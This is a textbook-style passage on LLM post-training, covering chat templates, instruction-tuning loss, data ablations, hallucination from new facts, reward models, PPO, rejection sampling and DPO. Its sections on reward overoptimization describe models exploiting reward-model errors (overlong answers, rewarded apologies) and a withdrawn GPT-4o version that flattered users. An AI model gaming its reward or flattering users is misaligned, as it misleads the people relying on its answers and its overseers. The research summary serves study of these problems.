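When someone uses the finished model, the software supplies everything up to and including the word "assistant", and the model continues from there. It is still continuing a document, but one in which an answer always comes next. During training, the closing marker counts as part of the answer, which is how the model learns to stop. The RLHF Book comes with a small training script that shows the change as it happens. Before training, a base model with about a billion parameters rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the role markers. After a few hundred steps, it gives short answers and stops.

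The design of the template seems to matter little. Lambert and colleagues trained an early version of their model with five templates and got average benchmark scores between 51.6 and 53.0, with four of the five within 0.4 points of one another. They did not use the highest-scoring template, which had a special end token instead of a line break after each answer, because it would have caused inconsistencies with later stages of training.

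Using a different template from the one used in training is a more serious mistake. The model may keep writing after its answer or write the user's next message. It may also just score lower, with no error message. The markers can also control how the model answers. In Nemotron-Cascade 2, an empty pair of "thinking" markers at the start of the answer makes the model reply directly, while an opening marker alone makes it write out its reasoning first. Developers usually store the template with the model's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, so that the same code formats conversations in training and in use.

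### The loss on the answer

Instruction tuning uses the same next-token loss as pretraining but leaves out, or masks, the prompt. Let $m_t$ be 1 for tokens in the answer and 0 for all others. The mean loss on one example is then

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\frac{\sum_{t} m_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{t} m_t}$$

The prompt still influences every prediction because it is part of $x_{<t}$. Masking only keeps the model from being trained to predict what users will write.

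Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. Their losses are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22, which add up to 2.53, so the mean is about 0.84. Most of the loss comes from the second token, and training will push hardest to make that token more likely.

When a conversation contains several answers, developers can train the model on all of them or only the last one. Using all of them gets more training out of each conversation, but the model also learns from any bad early answers.

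Another choice is how to average the loss over a batch, the group of examples behind each update of the parameters. Suppose the three-token answer shares a batch with a 27-token answer whose mean loss is 0.30. Averaging over all 30 tokens gives 0.35. Averaging the two answers' mean losses gives 0.57, because the short answer now counts for half of the result instead of a tenth. Lambert and colleagues noticed this difference when models trained with their own code did worse than models trained elsewhere. A widely used software library switched from one average to the other when it split a batch into smaller pieces. They fixed the problem by summing the losses without dividing, which weights all tokens equally and generally gave better results.

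### The training run and the choice of a checkpoint

Instruction tuning changes the parameters in smaller steps than pretraining does. For OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the peak learning rate (which sets the size of each step) was 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in instruction tuning. The runs are also short. Instruction tuning took six hours on 32 GPUs for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 and fifty hours on 64 GPUs for the 70-billion-parameter version.

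Runs this short can be repeated, and the Tülu 3 team repeated them with different random seeds. Five runs of the small model had average scores between 59.8 and 60.1, but three runs of the large one ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. A gap of a point or two between two large models may therefore be due to chance. The team kept the highest-scoring run of each size, which makes those scores look slightly too good, but it had also set aside other benchmarks that it did not look at during development.

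Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates for their reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, and compared the checkpoints on benchmarks. They then ran a "vibe test", a set of informal questions, on the best candidates. The final version is a weighted average of the parameters of two checkpoints.

Developers also have to decide when to stop training. The usual sign of overfitting is that the loss on held-out examples starts to rise while the loss on the training examples keeps falling. InstructGPT's supervised models reached this point after one pass through the data, but further passes improved their answers' reward model scores and human ratings. The developers therefore trained for 16 passes and chose a checkpoint by its reward model score. The held-out loss depends on how much probability the model gives to the labeler's exact wording, and a good answer can be worded differently.

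Recent teams have far more data and stop sooner. Lambert and colleagues found no benefit beyond two passes through the data, and Yang and colleagues got the best results after about one and a half. A model that really has overfitted tends to give answers that have the right form but little content.

### Broad data, targeted data and how much of each

To find out what each part of their data contributed, Lambert and colleagues removed one part at a time and retrained the 8-billion-parameter model.

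| Data removed | Average score | Largest change on a single test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | |
| WildChat conversations | 58.9 | AlpacaEval, from 12.4 to 7.5 |
| Safety data | 58.0 | Safety tests, from 93.1 to 74.7 |
| Prompts based on imaginary people | 58.6 | IFEval, from 72.8 to 53.6 |
| Mathematics data | 58.2 | GSM8K, from 76.2 to 64.1 |

AlpacaEval measures a win rate, with a language model as the judge. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems.

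Each kind of data mostly supports the skill it was meant for. The drops in the average are all larger than the differences between seeds, but some of the smaller effects on individual tests are doubtful. For example, the team says that the prompts based on imaginary people improved GSM8K, but its figures show a score 0.6 points higher without them. The effect on IFEval is far too large to be chance. However, GPT-4o wrote those prompts to cover the 25 types of constraint that IFEval uses, so the model was trained on the same types of constraint it was tested on.

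Ettinger and colleagues started from a mix of 100,000 examples, added as many as 100,000 more of a single kind, and trained OLMo 2 on the result. Extra mathematics data raised the score on a set of competition problems from 6.6 to 14.2 but lowered the IFEval score from 61.7 to 54.0. Extra data on following precise instructions raised the IFEval score to 74.1 but lowered the programming score from 23.2 to 14.6. Extra safety data had a similar effect on the programming score.

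The last result seems to contradict Lambert and colleagues, who found that their safety data hardly affected other skills. Part of the difference may be chance, since the programming test has only 164 problems. The proportions also differed, with safety examples making up 12% of Tülu 3's data but as much as half of the mix in the Olmo 3 trial. Targeted data evidently improves the skills it targets, and a broad mix helps to keep it from weakening others.

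Tülu 3's average score rose with each larger sample of the training data, up to the full set. Its GSM8K score improved a great deal, but its accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, fell. The RLHF Book suggests about a million prompts as a good basis for later training, with quickly diminishing returns beyond that. Ordinary chat needs much less data, and LIMA, a 2023 model, used only 1,000 examples.

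The model that instruction tuning starts from also affects the result. Ettinger and colleagues began the instruction tuning of Olmo 3 Instruct from the version of Olmo 3 Think that had just been instruction-tuned on about 2.3 million examples with long written reasoning. In a test with the 7-billion-parameter model, the average score was 47.8, compared with 44.5 when starting from the base model. Mathematics and coding improved most, while AlpacaEval stayed almost the same. The answers remained short and showed no trace of the earlier reasoning style. The better model had also had an extra round of training, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the reasoning itself.

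### Test questions in the training data

If a training set has millions of examples from public sources, some will probably overlap with the benchmarks. The model can then score well from memory, which looks the same as real improvement until someone tests the model on new questions.

Lambert and colleagues searched training prompts for runs of eight tokens that also appeared in a test question, and counted a match when such runs covered more than half of the question. They had to delete 11.3% of the examples in one mathematics dataset and 5.4% in WildChat. Average scores fell slightly after two of these clean-ups, as expected if leaked questions had produced some of the earlier gains.

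The method catches copies in which only the numbers differ, but it can miss a thorough paraphrase. The team also tried comparing questions by meaning, but could not reliably distinguish a paraphrase from a different question on the same subject. No such search would have caught the IFEval practice prompts, which share the test's types of instruction but not necessarily its wording.

### Facts the base model does not know

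Training on correct answers can also do harm if they contain facts the model never learned in pretraining. Researchers had often suspected that this teaches a model to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with short factual questions on a base version of Google's PaLM 2. They asked the model each question several times with different few-shot prompts, then sorted the questions into four groups, from always answered correctly to never answered correctly. They then trained the model on datasets with different proportions of unknown facts.

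The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned the unknown facts, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to the number learned. When the training set contained only unknown facts, test accuracy was 37.5% if the researchers stopped early and 25.8% if they continued until the model had learned them all. Three remedies are to stop training early, to remove the unknown facts, and to change their answers to "I don't know".

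Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. They trained the models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other facts the models had known before training. In the main experiment, accuracy on these test facts peaked at 93% and then dropped by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy did not drop.

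They also prevented most of the loss without leaving anything out. They first trained the model on known facts alone for one pass and froze a copy. For the rest of the training, they added a KL penalty to keep the model's output probabilities close to the copy's. The model still learned the new facts, but the loss of old ones shrank to about 2 points. In a more realistic test on 15,000 examples of ordinary instruction data, factual accuracy without the penalty fell 7.4 points from its peak but ended only 2.6 points below where it started, so the damage in normal instruction tuning may be modest.

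There are two main explanations for the effect. One is that the model learns a habit of guessing. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) mentions earlier work in which models were asked questions they could not answer and imitated the answers they had learned for unknown facts in training. The other explanation is that new facts interfere with similar old ones. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues invented places, gave them either realistic names, such as Bergadena, or random codes, and assigned them to real countries. After the model had learned a million of these facts, its accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names but by at most 4 with the codes. If the model had only learned to guess, the type of name should have made no difference.

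That is good evidence of interference, but the experiment covers only facts that the model used to know. It provides little evidence about how a model responds when asked about something it never knew, where habit may matter more. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen 3 model on ordinary instruction data, but varied how many of the answers' factual claims the base model already knew. They then asked it for biographies of 500 people.

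| Known claims in training | Refusals | Claims that Wikipedia supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three training sets contained the same number of refusals, yet the model trained only on known claims refused far more often. It seems to have learned to answer when it knew something and to refuse when it did not. A half-and-half mix did no better than unknown claims alone, so this time the harm was not proportional to the share of unknown claims. The model trained only on known claims was more accurate, but it refused so often that it gave fewer correct facts in total.

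Becker and colleagues found that training a model on its own unfiltered answers did not increase the share of its claims supported by Wikipedia, even though such answers might be expected to stay within its knowledge. The share was 34.0%, compared with 36.0% after training on the original human-written answers. Checking the model's answers against Wikipedia before training raised it to 42.3%. Training the same base model on the much larger Tülu 3 dataset gave only 34.4%.

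### What imitation leaves out

Even with perfect data, the loss does not distinguish a harmless synonym from a serious error, as Stiennon and colleagues noted in their work on summaries. In the three-token example, the second token's loss is the same whether the remaining 0.8 of the probability went to a synonym or to a serious error. If a developer has two plausible answers and knows which is better, this method can only train on the better one, so the model learns nothing from what is wrong with the other.

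Ettinger and colleagues found this limit with Olmo 3 Think. After instruction tuning, they trained the model further on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, and Olmo 3 got worse. But Olmo 3 improved when they paired Qwen3 32B's answers with poorer ones from a much smaller model and trained it to prefer the better answer in each pair.

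## Preference tuning with a reward model

InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Llama 2-Chat all learned from comparisons through a reward model, which scored their answers during training.

### Why this stage follows instruction tuning

A comparison is informative only if both answers attempt the task. When GPT-3 responded to a request for a frog story with more story prompts, any labeler would have preferred an actual story, and that choice would have shown nothing about what makes a story good. Sebastian Raschka gives the example of two correct explanations of gradient descent, a standard method for training models. One is the two sentences the user asked for, and the other is a page long. If the labeler chooses the short one, the model learns that the long one is worse.

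Developers usually take the first answers for comparison from an instruction-tuned model. Most of InstructGPT's comparison data came from supervised models, and a smaller part came from models already trained with PPO. Reinforcement learning needs a competent starting model because it can only reinforce answers that the model writes.

A frozen copy of the SFT model also serves as the reference model, and a KL penalty keeps the trained model close to it. Ouyang and colleagues prepared a separate version of their SFT model for this purpose, using two passes through the written answers instead of 16 and mixing in some pretraining text.

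This order is useful but not mathematically necessary, as Raschka points out, and Bai and colleagues did without human-written answers altogether.

### Collecting comparisons

InstructGPT's labelers first rated each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then ranked the 4 to 9 answers to each prompt. They could declare ties, which the researchers dropped before training.

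The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so no reward model could be expected to predict their choices perfectly. To test how well reward models predicted the choices of new people, the researchers split the labelers into five groups and trained each model on data from four of them. The models were 72.4% accurate for labelers in the training groups and 69.6% accurate for those in the remaining group.

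Meta collected single pairs of answers instead of rankings, which let it cover a wider range of prompts. As *Llama 2* describes, a labeler wrote a prompt, chose the better of two answers from different versions of the model, and recorded how much better it was. Meta's reward model for helpfulness was much more accurate on pairs where the labeler had recorded a large difference.

| Labeler's rating of the preferred answer | Reward model's accuracy |
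|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |
| All pairs | 63.2% |

Meta trained its next models only on pairs from the top two categories of a similar scale, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Labelers could also improve the preferred answer by editing it, and the edited version became a third answer, ranked above the other two.

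Even when a rater clearly prefers one answer, the reason can be ambiguous. If the chosen answer is shorter, friendlier and more accurate than the other, the comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered. Pairs that differ in only one respect are more informative, but answers sampled from a model usually differ in several.

### AI judges

Developers can also have a language model make the comparisons, as Anthropic did for judgments about harm and Zephyr's developers did for all comparisons. The model receives the request, two answers and instructions for choosing between them. It can label far more pairs than a developer could afford to have people label.

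When Meta asked GPT-4 to pick the better of two answers, it agreed with Meta's labelers on 58.6% of the helpfulness pairs and 58.1% of the safety pairs. Meta's specialised reward models reached 63.2% and 64.5%, but they had trained on data from the same labelers. GPT-4 did better than the two publicly available reward models in the test, without specific training for this task. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these figures are weak evidence about how well current models judge answers.

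Raschka warns that comparisons made by a model inherit its biases and blind spots. A single model acting as judge may also repeat the same mistake across a dataset, whereas different labelers' mistakes partly cancel out. When Meta used GPT-4 to compare finished chat models, it randomly swapped the order of the answers in case the judge favored one position. For tasks such as code, where a program can test the answer, Raschka recommends using that test instead of a model's judgment.

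### From comparisons to scores

A comparison only records a choice, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer. The usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

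Here $x$ is the request, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the other one and $r$ is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training the reward model means finding scores that make the labelers' actual choices probable, so the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

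Suppose the reward model gives the labeler's preferred answer a score of 1.2 and the other answer 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the labeler had chosen the other answer, the loss would have been 1.31. Training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the rejected answer. That probability is 27% in the first case and 73% in the second, so choices to which the model gave a low probability have the most effect.

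The formula also allows for disagreement among labelers. If 73 of 100 prefer the first answer, the average loss is lowest when the scores differ by about 1. The difference therefore reflects how consistently people prefer an answer, which is not quite the same as how much better it is. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the answers their labelers wrote scored 0 on average.

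A reward model is usually a language model with a different final layer, which outputs one number instead of a score for every possible next token. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every size of InstructGPT because training a 175-billion-parameter one was sometimes unstable. OpenAI also found that the reward model overfitted in a single pass when the pairs of answers were shuffled together, since each answer appears in several pairs. Keeping all the pairs from one ranking in the same batch prevented the overfitting.

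Meta started its Llama 2 reward models from checkpoints of the chat model, so that both would contain the same knowledge. A reward model that lacked some of that knowledge might give an invented fact a high score. For Llama 3, Meta started from the pretrained model instead. OpenAI found little difference between several starting points.

Llama 2 had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because training a single model to do well on both was difficult. During PPO, the reward was based on the safety score if the team had tagged the prompt as risky or the answer scored below 0.15 for safety, and on the helpfulness score otherwise.

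### The objective and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model, which researchers call the policy and write as $\pi$, so that its answers earn the highest possible average reward. The reward for one answer is

$$r(x, y) - \beta\, h(y), \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the model's answer, and $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's score, from which a penalty is subtracted. The penalty is $\beta$ times $h(y)$, the log of the ratio between the answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Averaged over the trained model's own answers, this log-ratio is the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model.

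Take a coefficient of 0.1 and two possible answers to the same request.

| | Reward model's score | Log-ratio | Penalty | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 2.0 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Second answer | 1.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.7 |

The reward model scores the first answer higher, but that answer is now about 150 times as likely as under the reference model. The second is less than three times as likely, so it has the higher net reward. With a coefficient below 0.05, the first answer would have the higher net reward. OpenAI used 0.02 for InstructGPT, and Meta used 0.01 or 0.005 for Llama 2, depending on the model's size. These values are hard to compare because each reward model has its own scale.

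Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from settling on one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. For InstructGPT, OpenAI also added a term for next-token prediction on pretraining text, to limit the loss of other abilities.

### One PPO update

Each round of InstructGPT's training began with 512 prompts from customers, and the current model wrote an answer to each. The reward model scored the finished answers. The penalty for each token depended on the probability the reference model gave that token.

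A fourth network, the value model, predicted the final reward from each point in an answer. In simplified form, the advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction, so an answer that earns 1.5 where the value model predicted 1.0 has an advantage of 0.5. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Without the prediction, a mediocre answer to an easy request could get more reinforcement than an excellent answer to a hard one.

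PPO also limits the size of each change. With InstructGPT's settings, raising a token's probability above 1.2 times its value at the time of sampling, or lowering it below 0.8 times, did not improve the objective any further. This protects the model from large changes based on a few unreliable scores.

The researchers split each batch into eight parts, updated the model on each part once, and then discarded the answers. The updated model wrote new answers for the next round. After 500 rounds it had written 256,000 answers, about eight for each prompt.

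The training data thus changes along with the model, unlike in instruction tuning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links this to unstable training and to answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. PPO also takes a lot of computation, because it uses four networks and the model has to write every answer it trains on. For the largest Llama 2 model, each round took about 330 seconds, so a run of 200 to 400 rounds took 18 to 37 hours. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train a 6.7-billion-parameter summarization model.

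### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model, and Meta relied on it for most of Llama 2-Chat's preference-tuning rounds. The reward model scores several answers to each prompt, and the chat model trains on the highest-scoring one with the ordinary instruction-tuning loss. This method needs no value model or token-by-token penalty.

Sampling more answers helps, but with diminishing returns. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 answers is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 30 is 2.0 above, and the best of 100 is 2.5 above. Sampling more randomly gives more varied answers to choose from. Meta found that the best amount of randomness changed during Llama 2's training and had to keep readjusting it.

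Meta's researchers compare rejection sampling and PPO by breadth and depth. Rejection sampling draws many answers to each prompt from a fixed model, while PPO draws one and updates the model before the next batch. Repeating rejection sampling with an updated model, as Meta did, makes the two methods more alike. But rejection sampling only trains the model to imitate the highest-scoring answers, whereas PPO also makes poor answers less likely.

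For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds of training without PPO. In each round, the best available model generated 10 to 30 answers per prompt, and the reward model selected one for instruction tuning. Meta then used DPO because it had taken less compute than PPO and given better results in Meta's tests. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes Llama 3's reward model as only a filter.

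Meta filtered training examples using both the reward model's scores and quality ratings from Llama 3, and the two often disagreed. The team kept examples that either method rated highly. In its tests, this found more of the good examples than either method alone.

### Reward overoptimization

A reward model only approximates people's judgment, so a search for high-scoring answers will also find answers that score higher than they deserve. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model scored a correct summary above one that reversed people's roles 97% of the time. But when labelers improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the better version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

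The same researchers tested what happens when training exploits such errors by training models with KL penalties of different strengths and asking labelers to judge the summaries. The summaries improved with mild optimization but got worse with more, and eventually people tended to prefer summaries that the reward model scored lower. Researchers call this reward overoptimization. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

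Studying the effect in detail would take a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They optimised a chat model against each proxy and compared the proxy's scores with the gold model's throughout the optimisation.

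They used both PPO and best-of-n sampling, which picks the answer with the highest proxy score but does no further training. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

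Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. Both depend on the reward model, and this $\beta$ is not the penalty coefficient. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2 in the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. When $d$ reaches 5, the entire gain is gone. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

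They also varied other parts of the set-up.

| Change | Effect on the gold score |
|---|---|
| Larger reward model | Higher peak and less overoptimization |
| More comparisons | Little benefit below about 2,000, then steady improvement |
| Larger chat model | Smaller gain, with the peak at nearly the same KL divergence |
| KL penalty | No improvement at a given KL divergence |

The last result is surprising, since the penalty is supposed to prevent overoptimization. In this experiment it had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings, and PPO's limit on each update already slowed the model's movement away from its starting point.

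They suggest two main causes of overoptimization. One is random error in the reward model. When many scores are noisy, the highest is often partly due to luck, so some of the apparent improvement isn't real. If errors and true quality are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, only half of any gain in the score is real on average. But such errors would only slow the improvement, so they don't explain why the gold score fell.

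The other cause is that optimization leads to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to favour length and then overrates answers that are far too long. Gao and colleagues think this explains most of the decline. In other experiments, they had seen models write very long answers even when short ones would have been better.

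The gold model is also a reward model, so it may share mistakes with the proxies, and the experiment cannot detect cases where the labels differ from what people really want. But Stiennon and colleagues found the same rise and fall with human judges, so the general pattern is probably real even if the exact formulas do not carry over.

### How it shows in a training run

In an ordinary run, developers have no gold model to check against, and the reward model's score usually keeps rising even when the answers get worse. To detect this overoptimization, they have to read the answers or get independent judgments. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists repetition, excessive length and an exaggerated style as typical signs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores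 to answers containing apologies.

Meta checked Llama 2's progress with a second reward model, trained on a variety of public data, and found no sign that the main one had become misleading. It suspected that regularly collecting new comparisons had helped prevent this. However, independent checks have to cover the right behaviour. Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* that OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users in April 2025, even though the company's metrics had looked good during training.

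Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of fresh comparisons. If training covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score should be $\beta d \log k$ higher than with a single round. They did not test this prediction. It assumes that each new reward model is as reliable as the first, and it cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

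### Later work on overoptimization

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall for DPO and related methods, measured by GPT-4's judgments instead of the gold score. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but another simple curve did about as well.

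Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly with

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that training allows. Whichever is smaller sets the limit. With few comparisons, moving further from the reference model brings no more real improvement and risks overoptimization. With a small KL allowance, extra comparisons go to waste. The allowance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

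The researchers tested how the formula depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the best achievable gold scores closely, much better than growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The experiment used no human labels, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a chat model.

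Other researchers have tried to make the reward itself more cautious. One approach is to train several reward models and trust a score less when they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several such rules from one formula:

$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

$\beta$ is again the KL coefficient, and the average is over the possible scores for one answer. Suppose two reward models score one answer 1 and 3, and another 1.9 and 2.1. Both answers average 2, but with $\beta = 0.1$ their cautious scores are 1.07 and 1.96. Training would favour the second answer, whose scores are closer together. The cautious score doesn't help when all the reward models make the same mistake, which is quite possible if they learned from the same comparisons.

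The KL penalty has a similar weakness. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a last resort because it limits how far a bad reward can move the model but does not improve the reward. The paper also mentions recent large training runs that succeeded without the penalty. One of them scored answers by fixed rules instead of a learned reward model, so its success is weak evidence that RLHF does not need the penalty.

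*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a different constraint, which steers training toward regions where small parameter changes have little effect on the objective, since reward models tend to be more accurate there. In the RLHF experiments, this gave a higher win rate than a KL penalty, as judged by a GPT model. Periodically replacing the reference model with a newer copy also led to regions where the reward model was more accurate.

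## Preference tuning without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) from the same objective as PPO, to avoid PPO's complexity and heavy use of compute. DPO training is much like instruction tuning, but with comparisons as the data.

### Deriving the loss

RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average score after the KL penalty. For a single request $x$, some algebra turns that objective into

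$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Its probabilities are the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then divided by $Z(x)$ so that they add up to 1.

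Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, and their scores are 1.1 and 1.0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy gives them 73% and 27%. With $\beta = 1$, it gives them 52.5% and 47.5%, which is much closer to the reference model.

The formula is no use for training as it stands, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible answers of just ten tokens. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved it for the score:

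$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends on the request but not on the answer. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so the term cancels:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

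Everything in this formula is a probability that a language model can compute. To get the DPO loss, put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and look for the parameters that make the labelers' choices most probable. With $h_\theta(y)$ as the log-ratio for an answer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

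This is the reward model's loss with $\beta$ times a log-ratio in place of the score, so the chat model acts as its own reward model.

The match with RLHF is exact only if Bradley-Terry describes people's choices correctly and the model fits them perfectly. Real data usually contains two answers to each request, and the loss does not directly constrain any other answers.

### One pair, worked through

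If the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one, the chosen answer is about seven times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected answer is about a twentieth as likely. Multiplying the gap of 5 by $\beta = 0.1$ gives 0.5, so the implied probability of the labeler's choice is 62% and the loss is 0.47. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69.

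The gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Its strength is $\beta$ times the implied probability of the wrong choice, which is 38% here. That probability would be 62% if the two log-ratios were swapped, and under 1% with a gap of 50 in the right direction. Training therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. A smaller $\beta$ lets the gap grow wider before the updates become small, so $\beta$ still controls how far the model moves from the reference.

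DPO uses only two networks, the model being trained and a reference model that never changes. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues computed the reference model's probabilities once in advance, so they did not have to keep that model in memory during training.

### Correcting for length

An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a long answer can have a large log-ratio just because of its length. Lambert and colleagues divided each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer to counteract the common bias toward long answers. If the chosen answer in the example has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 300, their log-ratios become +0.02 and −0.01. Because these numbers are so small, $\beta$ has to be much larger. With Tülu 3's value of 5, the loss on this pair is 0.62.

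The team chose this version after trying several methods on an early Tülu 3 model, using the same public set of comparisons.

| Method | Settings tried | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 to 52.9 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 to 55.5 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Only length-normalized DPO improved on the starting model. But it was also tried the most times, and its scores varied by more than ten points, far more than the best scores varied between methods.

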